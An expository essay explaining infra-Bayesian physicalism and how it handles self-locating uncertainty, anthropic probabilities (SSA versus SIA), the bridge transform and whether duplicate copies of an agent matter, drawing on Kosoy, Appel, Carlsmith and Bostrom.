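# Copies, simulations and self-location in infra-Bayesian physicalism

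## Why is it hard to reason about one's own copies?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it in late 2021, and Daniel Filan (2022) interviewed Kosoy about it a few months later on the podcast AXRP, in the episode *14 – Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The agent starts from hypotheses about the whole universe, in which no observer has a special place, and then locates itself by working out where its own program is running. It is "infra-Bayesian" because it can represent its ignorance with a set of unweighted probability distributions, rather than the single distribution an ordinary Bayesian agent uses, and it plans for the worst case.

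A program can run in one place, in ten, inside a simulation, or nowhere. The theory therefore bears on two hard questions that philosophers and cosmologists were debating long before it appeared: what to believe if one may have copies, and whether one's own existence is evidence for anything.

### Knowing the world but not one's place in it

Someone can know what the world is like and still not know which person, place or time in it is theirs. This is called self-locating uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates it with philosopher John Perry's case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However much he reads, he will still be lost until he can add that he is Lingens and that this is aisle five. David Lewis gave a starker example of two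 gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is.

Copies make this kind of ignorance common. Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the experimenter creates one observer in a plain white room; if tails, ten observers, each in a room that looks the same from the inside. An observer wakes in a white room, knowing only the set-up. How confident should she be that the coin landed tails?

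She doesn't know how the coin fell or, if it fell tails, which of the ten she is. The second question is easy to handle by itself, because given tails she has no reason to favour any room and so gives each a probability of one tenth. The dispute is over whether she should think tails more likely because there are more people she might be if the coin fell tails.

### One half or ten elevenths

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer reasons as if she were randomly drawn from the actual observers in some set, called her reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she gives a possible world more weight in proportion to how many observers in her situation it contains. The forum post *Anthropic probabilities* repeats a common wording of the two, in which SSA treats her as a draw from the observers who actually exist and SIA treats her as a draw from all possible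 observers.

The arithmetic is short. For SSA, multiply each world's prior probability by the fraction of the reference class that is in her situation:

- heads: 1/2 × 1/1 = 1/2
- tails: 1/2 × 10/10 = 1/2

If the class contains just the people in the rooms, the fraction is 1 either way and her credence in tails stays at 1/2. For SIA, multiply by the number of observers in her situation instead:

- heads: 1/2 × 1 = 1/2
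- tails: 1/2 × 10 = 5

Dividing by the total gives tails 5/5.5, or 10/11.

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 1*, uses a deliberately fanciful story to show how SIA and SSA differ. For SIA, God reaches blindly into a hat of possible people, once if a coin lands heads and ten times if it lands tails. A particular woman in the hat is therefore ten times likelier to be picked on tails. For SSA, God was determined to put her into whichever world he made, so she can't infer from her existence how many others he made. Carlsmith prefers SIA and admits that the SSA half of the story is not told neutrally. Nobody supposes that souls really go through a lottery, but it is fair to ask, as Carlsmith does, why either way of assigning credences should track the truth if nothing in the world corresponds to the draw.

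### Who belongs in the reference class?

SSA's answer of 1/2 depends heavily on the proviso about the class. Suppose that on heads the experimenter also creates nine other people, in rooms like the observer's but wearing blue jackets. The observer wears red, as do all ten people on tails. When she sees her red jacket, SIA and SSA both put tails at 10/11. SIA counts one red-jacketed person on heads against ten on tails, while SSA, with everyone in the class, compares a fraction of 1/10 with a fraction of 10/10. Ordinary conditioning gives the same answer, because there are ten people either way and a red jacket is ten times as likely on tails. An observer who kept tails at 1/2 and divided it among the ten people would learn nothing from her jacket.

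If the nine people in blue were instead nine chimpanzees in a jungle, SIA would still give tails a probability of 10/11, since it counts only people in her situation. SSA's answer depends on whether chimpanzees belong in the reference class. If they do, they play the same role as the people in blue, and the probability of tails is 10/11. If only people belong, it goes back to 1/2. Carlsmith treats this as a serious objection to SSA, and it is hard to disagree. She knows she is not a chimpanzee, and nobody has a good explanation of why including chimpanzees in the class should change how likely she thinks tails is.

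The original case has the same weakness, because the experimenter is also an observer. If the reference class includes the experimenter, the people in white rooms make up 1/2 of it on heads and 10/11 of it on tails, so SSA gives tails a probability of 20/31, about 0.65. As the class expands to include more outsiders who exist whichever way the coin falls and can tell that they are not in a white room, this probability rises towards 10/11.

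She could try to avoid the choice by including only observers whose evidence exactly matches her own. SSA then gives 1/2 even in the case of the jackets, and she again learns nothing from her red jacket. Nick Bostrom, who favours a version of SSA, argues against such a narrow class in *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of a 2002 book on the subject. A large enough universe contains freak observers, produced by chance from black-hole radiation or thermal fluctuations, and a few of them will have the illusion that the cosmic microwave background has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, whatever its real temperature. If the class contains only observers with our evidence, all of its members see 2.7 kelvin whether a theory gets the temperature right or wrong. Scientists therefore need at least a slightly wider class to test such theories against the measurement.

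Bostrom does not claim that such constraints pick out a single reference class. Some of the choice may be subjective, and he proposes judging an anthropic argument by how many reference classes it holds under. That test is sensible for cosmology, but it is less helpful to the woman in the white room because her answer changes with almost every class she tries.

SIA avoids most of this trouble, but it also has a boundary problem. One reader of Carlsmith's post objected that deciding who counts as "people in your epistemic situation" is also a judgement call, because it is unclear whether to include brains in jars fed the same signals, or computer programs. The question is a practical one for an agent that is itself a program. Carlsmith also concedes that SIA implies certainty that the world is infinite, and calls this a problem.

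### Why more careful probability does not settle it

In *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, Barlow (2025) formalized the problem on an ordinary probability space and proved that several attractive principles cannot all hold at once, so the conflict is not a slip that careful formalization would remove. The coin example is enough to show the conflict. The rooms are numbered from 1 to 10, and someone occupies room 1 whichever way the coin falls.

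The principle of indifference gives each of the ten rooms a probability of 1/10 once she knows that the coin fell tails. The principle of equivalent information requires her to agree about the coin with an outsider who telephones room 1, if she answers, because both then know that she is in room 1 and that the room is occupied, and neither has any further information. The outsider's credence stays at 1/2, because someone would have answered however the coin fell. The Principal Principle requires her credence before any call to match the coin's objective chance, which is also 1/2.

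Let t be her credence in tails before the call. By indifference, the probability of tails and room 1 is t/10, while the probability of heads and room 1 is 1 − t. Equivalent information makes these equal, so t/10 = 1 − t and t = 10/11. But the Principal Principle requires t = 1/2, which contradicts this result.

Barlow shows that the clash arises whenever the number of observers depends on chance (setting aside the possibility that there are none). If the observer gives up the Principal Principle, exactly one probability rule satisfies the other requirements, and it gives the SIA answer. If she keeps it, she can have SSA's 1/2 and indifference, but the result is odd. When she picks up the telephone and learns that she is in room 1, she must become 10/11 confident of heads, while the caller, who has the same information, stays at 1/2. The doomsday argument, which infers from our early place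 in human history that humanity will probably end soon, has the same structure.

Betting does not settle the question either. As Barlow notes, an observer who may have copies must first decide how to value the copies' gains and losses. Suppose every observer can buy a ticket that pays one pound if the coin fell tails. If she cares about the total winnings of everyone in the white rooms, the ticket is worth buying at any price below 10/11 of a pound, because ten people collect on tails. If she cares about the average, the limit is fifty pence. So the same coin supports both sets of odds, depending on what she values.

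In Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT), an agent makes the choice that would be best if all the copies made it together, given how each copy values what happens to the others. The agent assigns no probabilities to who or where it is.

### Agents that take their own existence for granted

SSA and SIA are rules for a reasoner who can compare a description of the world with the fact of being somewhere in it, but AIXI, the usual mathematical model of an ideal learner, has no obvious way to make that comparison. AIXI weighs all computable environments by simplicity and acts on the result. It is a Cartesian agent, meaning that a fixed boundary separates it from the world and its hypotheses are stated in terms of its own actions and observations. Each hypothesis is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns its next observation.

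A hypothesis of this kind gains or loses probability according to how well it predicts the agent's observations, but it assumes that the agent exists to receive them. If every hypothesis assumes this, the agent's existence has probability 1 under all of them, so by Bayes' rule it is not evidence for any of them over the others.

Such an agent in the white room can't use the hypothesis "the coin fell tails" until it adds "and my observations are those of room 4", along with the physical details of how events in room 4 become camera readings. Kosoy calls this addition a bridge rule, which a Cartesian agent needs to translate a physical theory into its own observations. On a natural way of coding hypotheses, specifying one room among ten takes about 3.3 bits, which cuts the weight of each tails hypothesis to roughly a tenth. The ten together then weigh about as much as the one for heads, so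 the agent gives heads a probability near 1/2. This looks like SSA's answer, but it comes from the number of bits needed to specify a room, and the agent never considered how likely either world was to contain it.

Kosoy takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the framework. Evolution and cosmology are partly theories of why we exist, and people count it in a theory's favour that it explains this. Kosoy told Filan that Cartesian agents cannot reason this way, because what happened before the agent existed is undefined for them. That seems too strong, since a Cartesian hypothesis could simulate a billion years of natural selection in order to predict a camera image. The difficulty is in giving the hypothesis credit for explaining why the agent exists. Marcus Ogren and Kosoy (2025) are more cautious in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a revision of the theory, where they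 say it is unclear how a Cartesian agent could use the fact that one hypothesis predicts the agent's existence more strongly than another does.

### A theory built to remove bridge rules

Kosoy and Appel set out to solve naturalized induction, not the puzzles about copies. Naturalized induction is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's name for the problem of building a theory of learning without a boundary between agent and world. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy presents bridge rules as the crux of this problem. Physicists prefer simple laws, and the laws they find are simple. But a Cartesian agent cannot use those laws until it has added a bridge rule that translates quantum fields into pixels, and this translation is very complex. The preference for simplicity that justified the whole approach must then be applied to the complex translation as well.

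In Kosoy's favourite illustration, someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. The AI considers the hypothesis that the fine-structure constant (a basic constant of physics) changes whenever all its pixels are black, and that physics is otherwise ordinary. A physicist would find this crazy, because black pixels in some camera are a complicated and unimportant physical event. But the Cartesian agent has a very short description for "all my pixels are black", so it treats the crazy hypothesis as almost as simple as ordinary physics. Ogren and Kosoy call this the problem of privilege and name it as the main motivation for the theory, which removes bridge rules because they give the observer this unearned privilege.

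Kosoy mentions an earlier attempt, Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, but says that it had problems and found little follow-up. In Kosoy and Appel's solution, hypotheses describe the universe impartially, and the agent searches each one for its own source code. An agent that does this is called a physicalist agent. Under a hypothesis which implies that the universe runs the agent's program on certain inputs, the agent expects to see those inputs. The theory's central operation, the bridge transform, works out which computations a given physics runs, and no separate bridge rule is needed.

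The agent's existence is then no longer an axiom, because a hypothesis may imply that the agent's program runs somewhere or that it does not. Ogren and Kosoy say that the agent will choose its actions mainly by considering the hypotheses under which it has some influence. This also affects how the agent treats copies. It locates itself by asking whether the universe runs its program on a given input, and the answer is a yes, a no or a probability, not a count of copies. When Filan asked Kosoy to compare a universe with one copy to a universe with ten, Kosoy agreed that the number makes no difference to such an agent.

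Ogren and Kosoy write that the theory addresses several problems it wasn't designed to solve, anthropic problems among them, and they take this as evidence that it captures something deep. Their argument would be stronger if they had applied the theory to the standard anthropic puzzles. Their published remarks on anthropics are brief, so for most of those puzzles the reader has to work out the theory's answer from its definitions.

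## How does a physicalist agent find itself in the universe?

A physicalist agent has to establish that the universe runs its program with a red room as input before it can predict that it is about to see one. Most of the mathematics is for defining exactly what "runs" means.

### Programs and physical states

The theory starts with a finite set of programs, each of which outputs a symbol from a finite alphabet. A computational universe assigns an output to every program, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. If there are two programs and each outputs 0 or 1, Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one member is correct, but an agent doesn't have time to compute every output, so it has to treat several members as possible. For example, a program that calculates 7 × 9 might output 63 in one member of Γ and 64 in another.

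Filan asked about programs that never halt, which have no output, and Kosoy replied that they cause no problems. Every member of Γ assigns each of them an output anyway, but nothing physical can confirm or refute it, so the agent stays uncertain about it forever.

Alongside Γ, each hypothesis has a set Φ of physical states, each of which is an entire history of the universe rather than a snapshot. Φ can differ between hypotheses, because one may describe the world in terms of quantum fields and another in terms of tables and chairs, but all hypotheses share the same Γ. Kosoy and Appel therefore define the agent's goals in terms of computations. If the goals referred to tables, the agent would need a rule for finding tables among quantum fields, which would reintroduce a bridge rule.

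A hypothesis, written Θ, is a joint belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x a physical state. It is a set of what Kosoy and Appel call contributions. A contribution gives each pair a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to at most 1, so it is like a probability distribution with some of the probability possibly missing. The set must be topologically closed and contain at least one full distribution, every average of two of its members, and every contribution obtained by lowering a member's weights. The set assigns no probabilities to its members, and this kind of uncertainty is called Knightian. The worst case for a plan is the member that gives it the highest expected loss.

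When the agent supposes that a program outputs 0, it considers only the contributions that put no weight on any other output. The weights in a contribution can add up to less than 1, so the agent doesn't have to scale them back up.

The belief has to be joint because it must connect outputs with physical events. In Kosoy's example, a computer is about to display the result of a calculation. The agent doesn't know the result or which number will appear on the screen, but it is sure that the two will match. Kosoy calls this connection entanglement. The agent isn't given a list of the physical events that count as running a given program. Different hypotheses connect programs and physics in different ways, and the agent's evidence favours some over others.

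A hypothesis must specify how physical states depend on outputs, which may resemble a bridge rule. But this dependence can be quite general, for instance that a working calculator displays the right answer, and it need not mention the agent's camera. Whether such hypotheses are simple depends on how one measures simplicity. Kosoy told Filan that the 2021 work had not explicitly defined a simplicity prior for them, but thought it would not be hard to construct one like Solomonoff's, the standard prior that favours short programs. The claim that the theory avoids the added complexity of bridge rules is therefore plausible but not yet proved.

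### When does a universe run a program?

Kosoy's informal test for whether the universe runs a program is counterfactual. It compares what the hypothesis implies about the physical world if the program outputs 0 with what it implies if the program outputs 1. If the world looks the same in both cases, the agent has no reason to think that the universe runs the program. If the two worlds have nothing in common, the universe certainly runs it.

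To make this precise, the theory introduces a set α, a subset of Γ. It contains the computational universes that the physical world does not tell apart, and Kosoy and Appel call the information it carries the physically manifest facts. A program runs, according to α, if every member of α gives it the same output. The smaller α is, the more programs run. With two programs, α could be any of these sets, among others:

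- {00, 01, 10, 11}: neither program runs.
- {00, 01}: the first program runs and outputs 0, and the second does not run.
- {01}: both programs run.
- {00, 11}: neither program runs, but it is manifest that their outputs agree.

The last set would fit a world containing a device that lights up when the two outputs match and reveals nothing else about them. So α can hold more than a list of running programs, although a list is enough for most purposes.

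The bridge transform takes a hypothesis Θ about pairs (y, x) and returns a set of contributions over triples (y, α, x). A contribution belongs to the result if it meets two conditions:

1. It puts weight only on triples in which y is a member of α.
2. Take any rule that replaces each computational universe with some computational universe, possibly itself. Apply the rule to y in every triple, leaving α and x alone. Delete the weight on every triple whose new y lies outside α, and then ignore α. What remains must be a member of Θ, whichever rule one chose.

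The first condition requires the correct assignment of outputs to be among those that the physical world leaves open. The second is a stricter form of the counterfactual test. If α contains both 0 and 1 as outputs of a program, the choice between them should make no physical difference. Swapping one for the other while keeping the physical state fixed should therefore give a result that Θ already permits. If Θ does not permit it, the output did make a physical difference, and α was too large.

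One of the rules leaves every y unchanged. For this rule, the second condition guarantees that the transform adds information about α without changing the agent's existing beliefs about programs and physics.

The definition uses all replacement rules, including ones that arbitrarily change the outputs of many unrelated programs at once. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to quantum physics, acknowledges that this part of the definition does not feel fully principled. Members of Γ are assignments of outputs to programs, and an arbitrary rule does not depend on that structure. Kosoy and Appel defend the definition mainly by its mathematical properties. For example, a more detailed description of the same universe can reveal more running programs but can never make one disappear.

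Because of this property, the agent can never rule out that a program is running, since a more detailed description could always reveal a computation that was too small to notice before. It can only put a limit on the probability that the program is not running. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published in April 2025, offers a second, "conservative" version of the transform without this restriction.

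### A program that may or may not be running

Proposition 2.6 of the 2021 work gives that limit for a single program with two possible outputs. Suppose, for illustration, that a lamp is on with probability 0.8 if the program outputs 0 and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1, and that the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output.

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Program outputs 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
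| Program outputs 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Overlap (the smaller of the two) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The overlap, which is the part of the lamp's behaviour that would be the same whatever the program did, adds up to 0.5. The remaining 0.5 is the total variation distance between the two rows, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.5 + 0.5)/2. According to the proposition, the highest probability that the program is not running is 1 minus this distance, or 0.5.

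The proof in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism: proofs part I* divides the probability this way. If the program outputs 0, we assign 0.3 of the 0.8 for "lamp on" to α = {0, 1}, where the program does not run, and the remaining 0.5 to α = {0}, where it does. We assign all of the 0.2 for "lamp off" to α = {0, 1}.

Next, we apply the rule that turns output 0 into output 1. The 0.5 on α = {0} disappears, because 1 is not in that set. The rest has output 1, with a weight of 0.3 on "lamp on" and 0.2 on "lamp off". Θ permits weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and therefore anything lower, so the contribution passes. If we had assigned 0.4 of "lamp on" to α = {0, 1}, the rule would have produced output 1 and "lamp on" with a weight of 0.4. Θ permits at most 0.3, so that contribution would fail.

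A lamp controlled by a fair coin would reproduce both rows of the table. If the coin lands heads, the lamp comes on with probability 0.6, whatever the program outputs. If it lands tails, the lamp is on when the output is 0 and off when it is 1. The program has to run only when the coin lands tails, so the 0.5 is the probability that the program runs, not the degree to which it runs.

If the two rows were identical, the distance would be 0 and the program might well not be running. If the lamp were always on for 0 and always off for 1, the distance would be 1 and the program would certainly be running.

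### The red room

An agent's program, which Kosoy and Appel call G, takes the agent's history as input and outputs an action. The agent can refer to G because a program can obtain its own source code by a standard trick called quining. The agent can therefore apply the same test to G as to any other program.

In Kosoy's example, the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It supposes first that G outputs "raise the left hand" on the input "red room", and then that G outputs "raise the right hand" on the same input. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe runs G on "red room", which is what it means for the hypothesis to predict that the agent will see a red room.

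To fill in the details, let there be two possible inputs, red and green, and two actions, L and R. Γ then has four members, where RL, for example, stands for raising the right hand on red and the left on green. Consider three hypotheses:

- There is only a red room, and the physical state records which hand goes up in it. If the left hand goes up, α = {LL, LR}, so G runs on red and not on green.
- There are two rooms, one of each colour, and the state records a hand in each. α has a single member, and G runs on both inputs.
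- There is no one anywhere. α contains all four members of Γ, so G does not run.

The agent expects red under the first hypothesis. Under the second, it has two divergent copies, because its program runs on different histories in the same universe. Under the third, it does not exist. None of these results requires the agent to describe a camera or locate a room.

The test can work even when the agent is unable to act on its surroundings. A prisoner with both hands tied can still see that the cell is red, and deciding to raise a hand would leave some trace in the prisoner's brain, or in the memory of a computer, even if the hand never moved. A sufficiently detailed Φ would therefore distinguish deciding to raise the hand from not deciding to. If Φ recorded only hands, the hypothesis would not establish whether anyone was there. The transform would then leave both possibilities open, which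 seems right given so little detail.

Chance is easy to include. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent ever exists. On heads nothing happens, and on tails the agent wakes in a red room and raises its left or right hand. There are three physical states, "heads", "tails and left" and "tails and right", and we can describe this world by giving each a weight of 1/2. The three weights add up to 1.5, but whatever G outputs, one of the tails states is impossible and the weights of the other two states add up to 1.

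Proposition 4.1 covers hypotheses of this form, in which a single list of weights applies throughout and a computational universe only determines which states are possible. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism: proofs part II* (Kosoy, 2021) proves it. If the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty over Γ, α in a given physical state is the set of all computational universes compatible with that state. As always, α can also be a smaller set, because more programs might be running than the hypothesis requires. The proposition also holds for a set of lists of weights instead of a single list.

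In the coin example, "heads" is compatible with both outputs, so α = {L, R} and G does not run. "Tails and left" is compatible only with L, so α = {L} and G runs. So the probability that the agent does not exist is at most 1/2. The total variation distance gives the same answer, because the two distributions over the three states are (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2).

The lamp with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 does not have this form, because the weight of "lamp on" depends on the output. It would have this form if the physical state also recorded the imaginary coin inside the lamp. Proposition 4.1 would then give α = {0, 1} when the lamp ignores the program and a set with one member when it shows the output, so the limit would again be 0.5.

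Kosoy and Appel use the proposition to check that the theory agrees with the Cartesian one where it should. If an agent interacts with an ordinary environment that doesn't simulate the agent, then under the transform G runs on exactly the histories that occur. Every policy therefore has the same expected loss as it would for a Cartesian agent.

### Longer histories

Most histories contain more than one observation. An agent might see a red room, raise its left hand and then see a green room. In the formalism, the agent also acts once before its first observation, but that action makes no difference here.

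A history is instantiated when the universe runs G on it and on every earlier stage of it, and each earlier run produces the action that the history records. This means that, at each of these stages, all members of α must assign G the same action. Kosoy and Appel call such a history, together with the last action, an experienced history.

In the example, the universe must run G on both "saw red, raised left hand, saw green" and "saw red", and G's output on "saw red" must be to raise the left hand. Otherwise nobody lived through the history, and a machine that runs G on the longer input is only running the program with a false memory.

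Because the theory gives the agent access to a computer, it adds one more requirement. If a history includes the computer's report that a program output 1, the program must also output 1 in the computational universe y. The agent can then rely on its computer as it relies on its memory.

### Choosing a policy once

A policy, written π, specifies an action for every possible history. To score a policy, the agent goes through these steps:

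1. Apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately.
2. Ignore the physical states, and average the results using the prior probabilities of the hypotheses.
3. Keep only the contributions whose weight lies entirely on pairs (y, α) that are compatible with the policy.
4. Find the highest expected loss among them.

The agent chooses the policy with the lowest score. The loss depends on y and α, which describe which programs run and what they output. How the loss should treat an agent with several divergent copies is a separate question.

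The order of the first two steps matters because averaging hypotheses can lose information that each one contains. Suppose that under one hypothesis a lamp shows the output of a program, and under another it always shows the opposite. The program runs in both cases. If the agent averaged the two hypotheses first, the lamp could be on half the time whatever the output was, and the program would no longer need to run.

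Kosoy told Filan that the formalism is "actually updateless" and that the agent just decides on a policy in advance. The agent doesn't revise its probabilities when it observes something, but it can still learn from evidence because its policy can prescribe different actions after different observations.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, each with a prior probability of 1/2. Under the first, the agent finds itself in a red room, where raising the left hand gives a loss of 0 and raising the right hand gives a loss of 1. Under the second, it finds itself in a green room, where the losses are swapped. The policy's action for red doesn't affect the loss under the second hypothesis, because the universe never runs G on red there. So the agent can choose its action for red by considering only the first hypothesis, and its action for green by considering only the second. The policy "left on red,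 right on green" has an expected loss of 0, its opposite has an expected loss of 1, and the two policies that ignore the colour have an expected loss of 1/2. An ordinary Bayesian who looked at the room and then updated would make the same choices.

The two methods can give different results when the universe runs G on both inputs under a single hypothesis, since the action on red may then affect what happens to the copy that sees green. They can also differ because an agent with Knightian uncertainty evaluates the policy as a whole, and the contribution that is worst for the whole policy need not be the worst for each room separately. Scoring whole policies keeps the agent from abandoning a plan that it had good reason to adopt, which it might do if it reconsidered in each room and prepared for the worst case there.

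### Answering only for real memories

The third step depends on what it means for a pair (y, α) to be compatible with a policy. Kosoy and Appel reject what they call the naive definition, which requires G to output what the policy prescribes on every history, because it makes the agent responsible for runs of its program that start from invented memories.

Suppose someone runs G on "saw red, raised left hand, saw green", although the universe never runs it on "saw red" and no left hand ever went up. Under the naive definition, the agent must take that run into account when it chooses its action for this history. But an agent that takes such runs into account can't trust its own memory, and so has no way to learn. Kosoy and Appel conclude that no theorem could guarantee that the agent learns in such a setting.

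The alternative, Definition 1.5, is the "fair" counterfactual. It requires G to follow the policy only on histories that agree with y about the computer's reports, and only if the universe runs G on every earlier stage and G produces the recorded action each time. The universe need not run G on the final stage. In the red-room example, the policy's choice for green counts even if there is no green room. This is harmless because nothing physical depends on that choice.

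For the run with the invented past, the fair definition leaves the output of G open. The agent assumes neither that the copy will follow its policy nor that it won't, and prepares for whichever is worse, so it cannot gain anything by adjusting its policy to suit such a copy. When it chooses an action for a given history, it considers only the cases in which it really lived through that history. This will matter for Boltzmann brains, which are observers that form by chance with a complete set of false memories.

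A fair agent could also miss rewards that a naive one could earn. If a powerful simulator rewarded agents for what they did after an entirely fictional past, the fair agent would not try to earn the reward. Kosoy and Appel would presumably accept this, since they think it unfair to hold an agent accountable for fake memories.

They describe the definition as tentative. In 2021 they had one result to support it, which was that a policy's choices for impossible histories do not affect which pairs count as compatible with the policy. A history is impossible if it records an action that the policy would not have taken. The result is reassuring but modest, and they hoped to justify the definition properly by proving that agents that use it can learn. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the naive definition for simplicity and notes that its theorems hold under either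 definition.

### Why ordinary probability will not do

The theory needs sets of contributions because the test for which programs are running and the scoring of policies both fail with a single probability distribution.

If the agent is certain that a program outputs 0, the program counts as running even if it has no connection with the physical world. For the program not to run, α would have to be {0, 1}, and the second condition would then require Θ to permit the swap from 0 to 1. But Θ gives no weight to output 1, so α can only be {0}.

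Being less certain doesn't help much. Suppose the agent gives each output a probability of 1/2. The rule that turns every output into 0 moves any weight on α = {0, 1} to output 0. If the contribution is a full distribution, output 0 already has all of the 1/2 that Θ permits, so no more can be added. Every full distribution that passes the test therefore has the program running. Contributions with some of their probability missing can still have it not running, so the failure is not quite complete. If the agent instead has Knightian uncertainty about the output, Θ permits all of the weight to be on 0 or all on 1, so the swap always succeeds and the program need not run.

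The scoring of policies fails in a different way. Suppose the agent is certain that it will raise its left hand on seeing red. Raising the left hand gives a loss of 0.2, and raising the right hand would give a loss of 0.9. The policy of raising the left hand scores 0.2. For the policy of raising the right hand, the third step leaves only the contribution that has no weight anywhere, because every other contribution conflicts with the policy, so the expected loss is 0. The agent would then prefer the worse action because it was certain not to take it. If it has Knightian uncertainty about its own action, the policies correctly score 0.2 and 0.9.

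So an agent needs to be uncertain in this way about what it will do and about the output of any program it wants to look for in the universe. This makes it doubtful that there is an objective fact about which programs a universe runs. If a hypothesis fixes a program's output, the program counts as running under that hypothesis, even if nobody ever computes that output. Two agents with different mathematical knowledge could then disagree about which programs the same universe runs.

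Kosoy and Appel raise this worry and offer a partial answer. An agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned that a program outputs 0, the universe contains a record of that fact. Another agent that knows this should agree that the fact is manifest. This answer works for facts that some agent has learned, but it is less clear how it applies to a hypothesis that an agent is only considering, which may fix outputs that nobody has worked out. Kosoy and Appel suggest looking for a theorem under which physicalist agents would come to agree about which facts are manifest, but they list it among the problems they do not yet know how to approach.

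## Does it matter how many identical copies there are?

The number of identical copies does not matter to a physicalist agent. Kosoy told Filan that it makes no difference whether the universe runs one copy of the agent on a certain input or eighty, and added that the number of copies is "not even a well-defined thing." The agent's indifference follows from the mathematics, while Kosoy argues that there is no such number by appealing to how computer hardware works.

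Both claims are about duplicates, which are further physical runs of the agent's program on the same history. They don't cover copies with different histories. If the universe runs the agent on both "red room" and "green room", Kosoy is willing to count two copies. The 2021 post by Kosoy and Appel also describes hypotheses that contain no copies of the agent, one copy or several. This is consistent with both claims because Kosoy and Appel tell copies apart by their histories. Two histories belong to the same copy if they are stages of one life, as "saw red" and "saw red, raised left hand, saw green" are. "Saw red" and "saw green" can't be stages of one life, so they belong to different copies.

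### What a second run changes

The agent from the earlier example sees red or green and raises its left or right hand. Here we assume it raises its left hand whatever it sees. The table gives the largest α that each universe allows, with the action on red written first.

| Rooms in the universe | Largest α |
|---|---|
| One red | {LL, LR} |
| Ten red | {LL, LR} |
| One red, one green | {LL} |
| Ten red, one green | {LL} |

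Ten red rooms contain ten runs of the same program on the same input, so all ten copies raise the same hand. The physical state records ten hands instead of one, but ten raised left hands rule out exactly the same computational universes as one. Adding a green room does make a difference, because it reveals what the program outputs on another input.

Since the loss depends only on y and α, every policy gets the same score with ten red rooms as with one.

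Proposition 2.11 of the 2021 post generalizes this. If we describe a universe in more detail, and the new detail depends on the outputs of programs only through what the old description already contained, then the belief about which computations run does not change. Kosoy and Appel state this as a fact about levels of description, but it also covers duplicates. Once the physical state records the hand in the first room, the hand in the second room follows from it and adds no information about the program.

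Duplicates can still matter through their effects. If ten duplicates each pull a lever that starts a different program, the agent's choice decides whether ten other programs run, and the agent may care a great deal about those programs.

### The argument from thicker wires

Kosoy's argument that the number is not well defined goes through a series of machines, all of which run the same AI on the same input:

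1. Two servers stand in two different rooms. It is natural to call this two copies.
2. The two servers stand next to each other in one room. Distance shouldn't matter, so there are presumably still two.
3. There is a single computer, but it computes every byte twice to protect against random errors from cosmic rays.
4. There is a single computer with thicker wires. We could think of each thick wire as two thin ones lying side by side.

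If the number stays at two throughout, then a computer with thick wires contains more copies than one with thin wires, and an AI would need to know how much copper its computer contains to know how many copies of it exist. If the number drops to one at some point, we need to say where, and Kosoy sees no clear boundary. A physicalist can avoid the problem by denying that there was ever a fact about how many copies there were.

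As it stands, the argument proves less than Kosoy wants, because the number of copies could be vague in some cases and still exist. Heaps exist even though nobody can say which grain of sand turns a pile into one. Likewise, the number of copies might be vague for the third machine and clearly two for the first. Vagueness would still be a problem for SIA, which weights worlds by the number of copies.

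It is also possible to reject the third step, and a paper that appeared fifteen years before the theory gives a reason to.

### Does a second run add experience?

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and he defends Duplication.

To find out when one mind becomes two, Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a mind and its virtual surroundings. First we picture a plane along the middle of every wire, across which no current happens to flow. Then we slide a thin sheet of insulation into that plane. Finally, we pull the two halves apart, adjust the power supply and do the same for the memory and the logic gates, which leaves two computers. Picturing a plane changes nothing, and pulling the insulated halves apart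 only changes where they are, so the second mind must appear when the insulation goes in. The insulation would let each half respond separately if it received a different input. Without it, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half.

By this test, Kosoy's two servers support two minds whichever rooms they are in, and the machine with thick wires supports one. The computer that computes every byte twice could work in two ways. If it merges the two results after each operation, the halves can never diverge. Bostrom considers circuits of this kind and finds only one mind, because the doubled parts are single operations, far too simple to have experiences. If the computer runs the whole program twice and compares the results at the end, there are two minds. Kosoy doesn't specify which design is meant, which is why the third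 step is so hard to judge.

Bostrom's boundary is principled but not sharp. Suppose the insulation lets each signal through with some probability, which we gradually lower from 1 to 0. There seems to be no particular probability at which a second mind appears. A similar problem arises for a single computer whose logic gates follow their rules only with a certain probability, but which runs the program correctly by luck. Bostrom concludes that experience can exist in fractional quantities. A machine might support 0.85 of a mind, and the experience would feel exactly as it does in a whole one.

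Bostrom explains that 0.3 of a pain is less than a whole pain in the same sense that one pain is less than two. He argues that rejecting Duplication would not get rid of such fractions, because the same question arises with a single unreliable computer.

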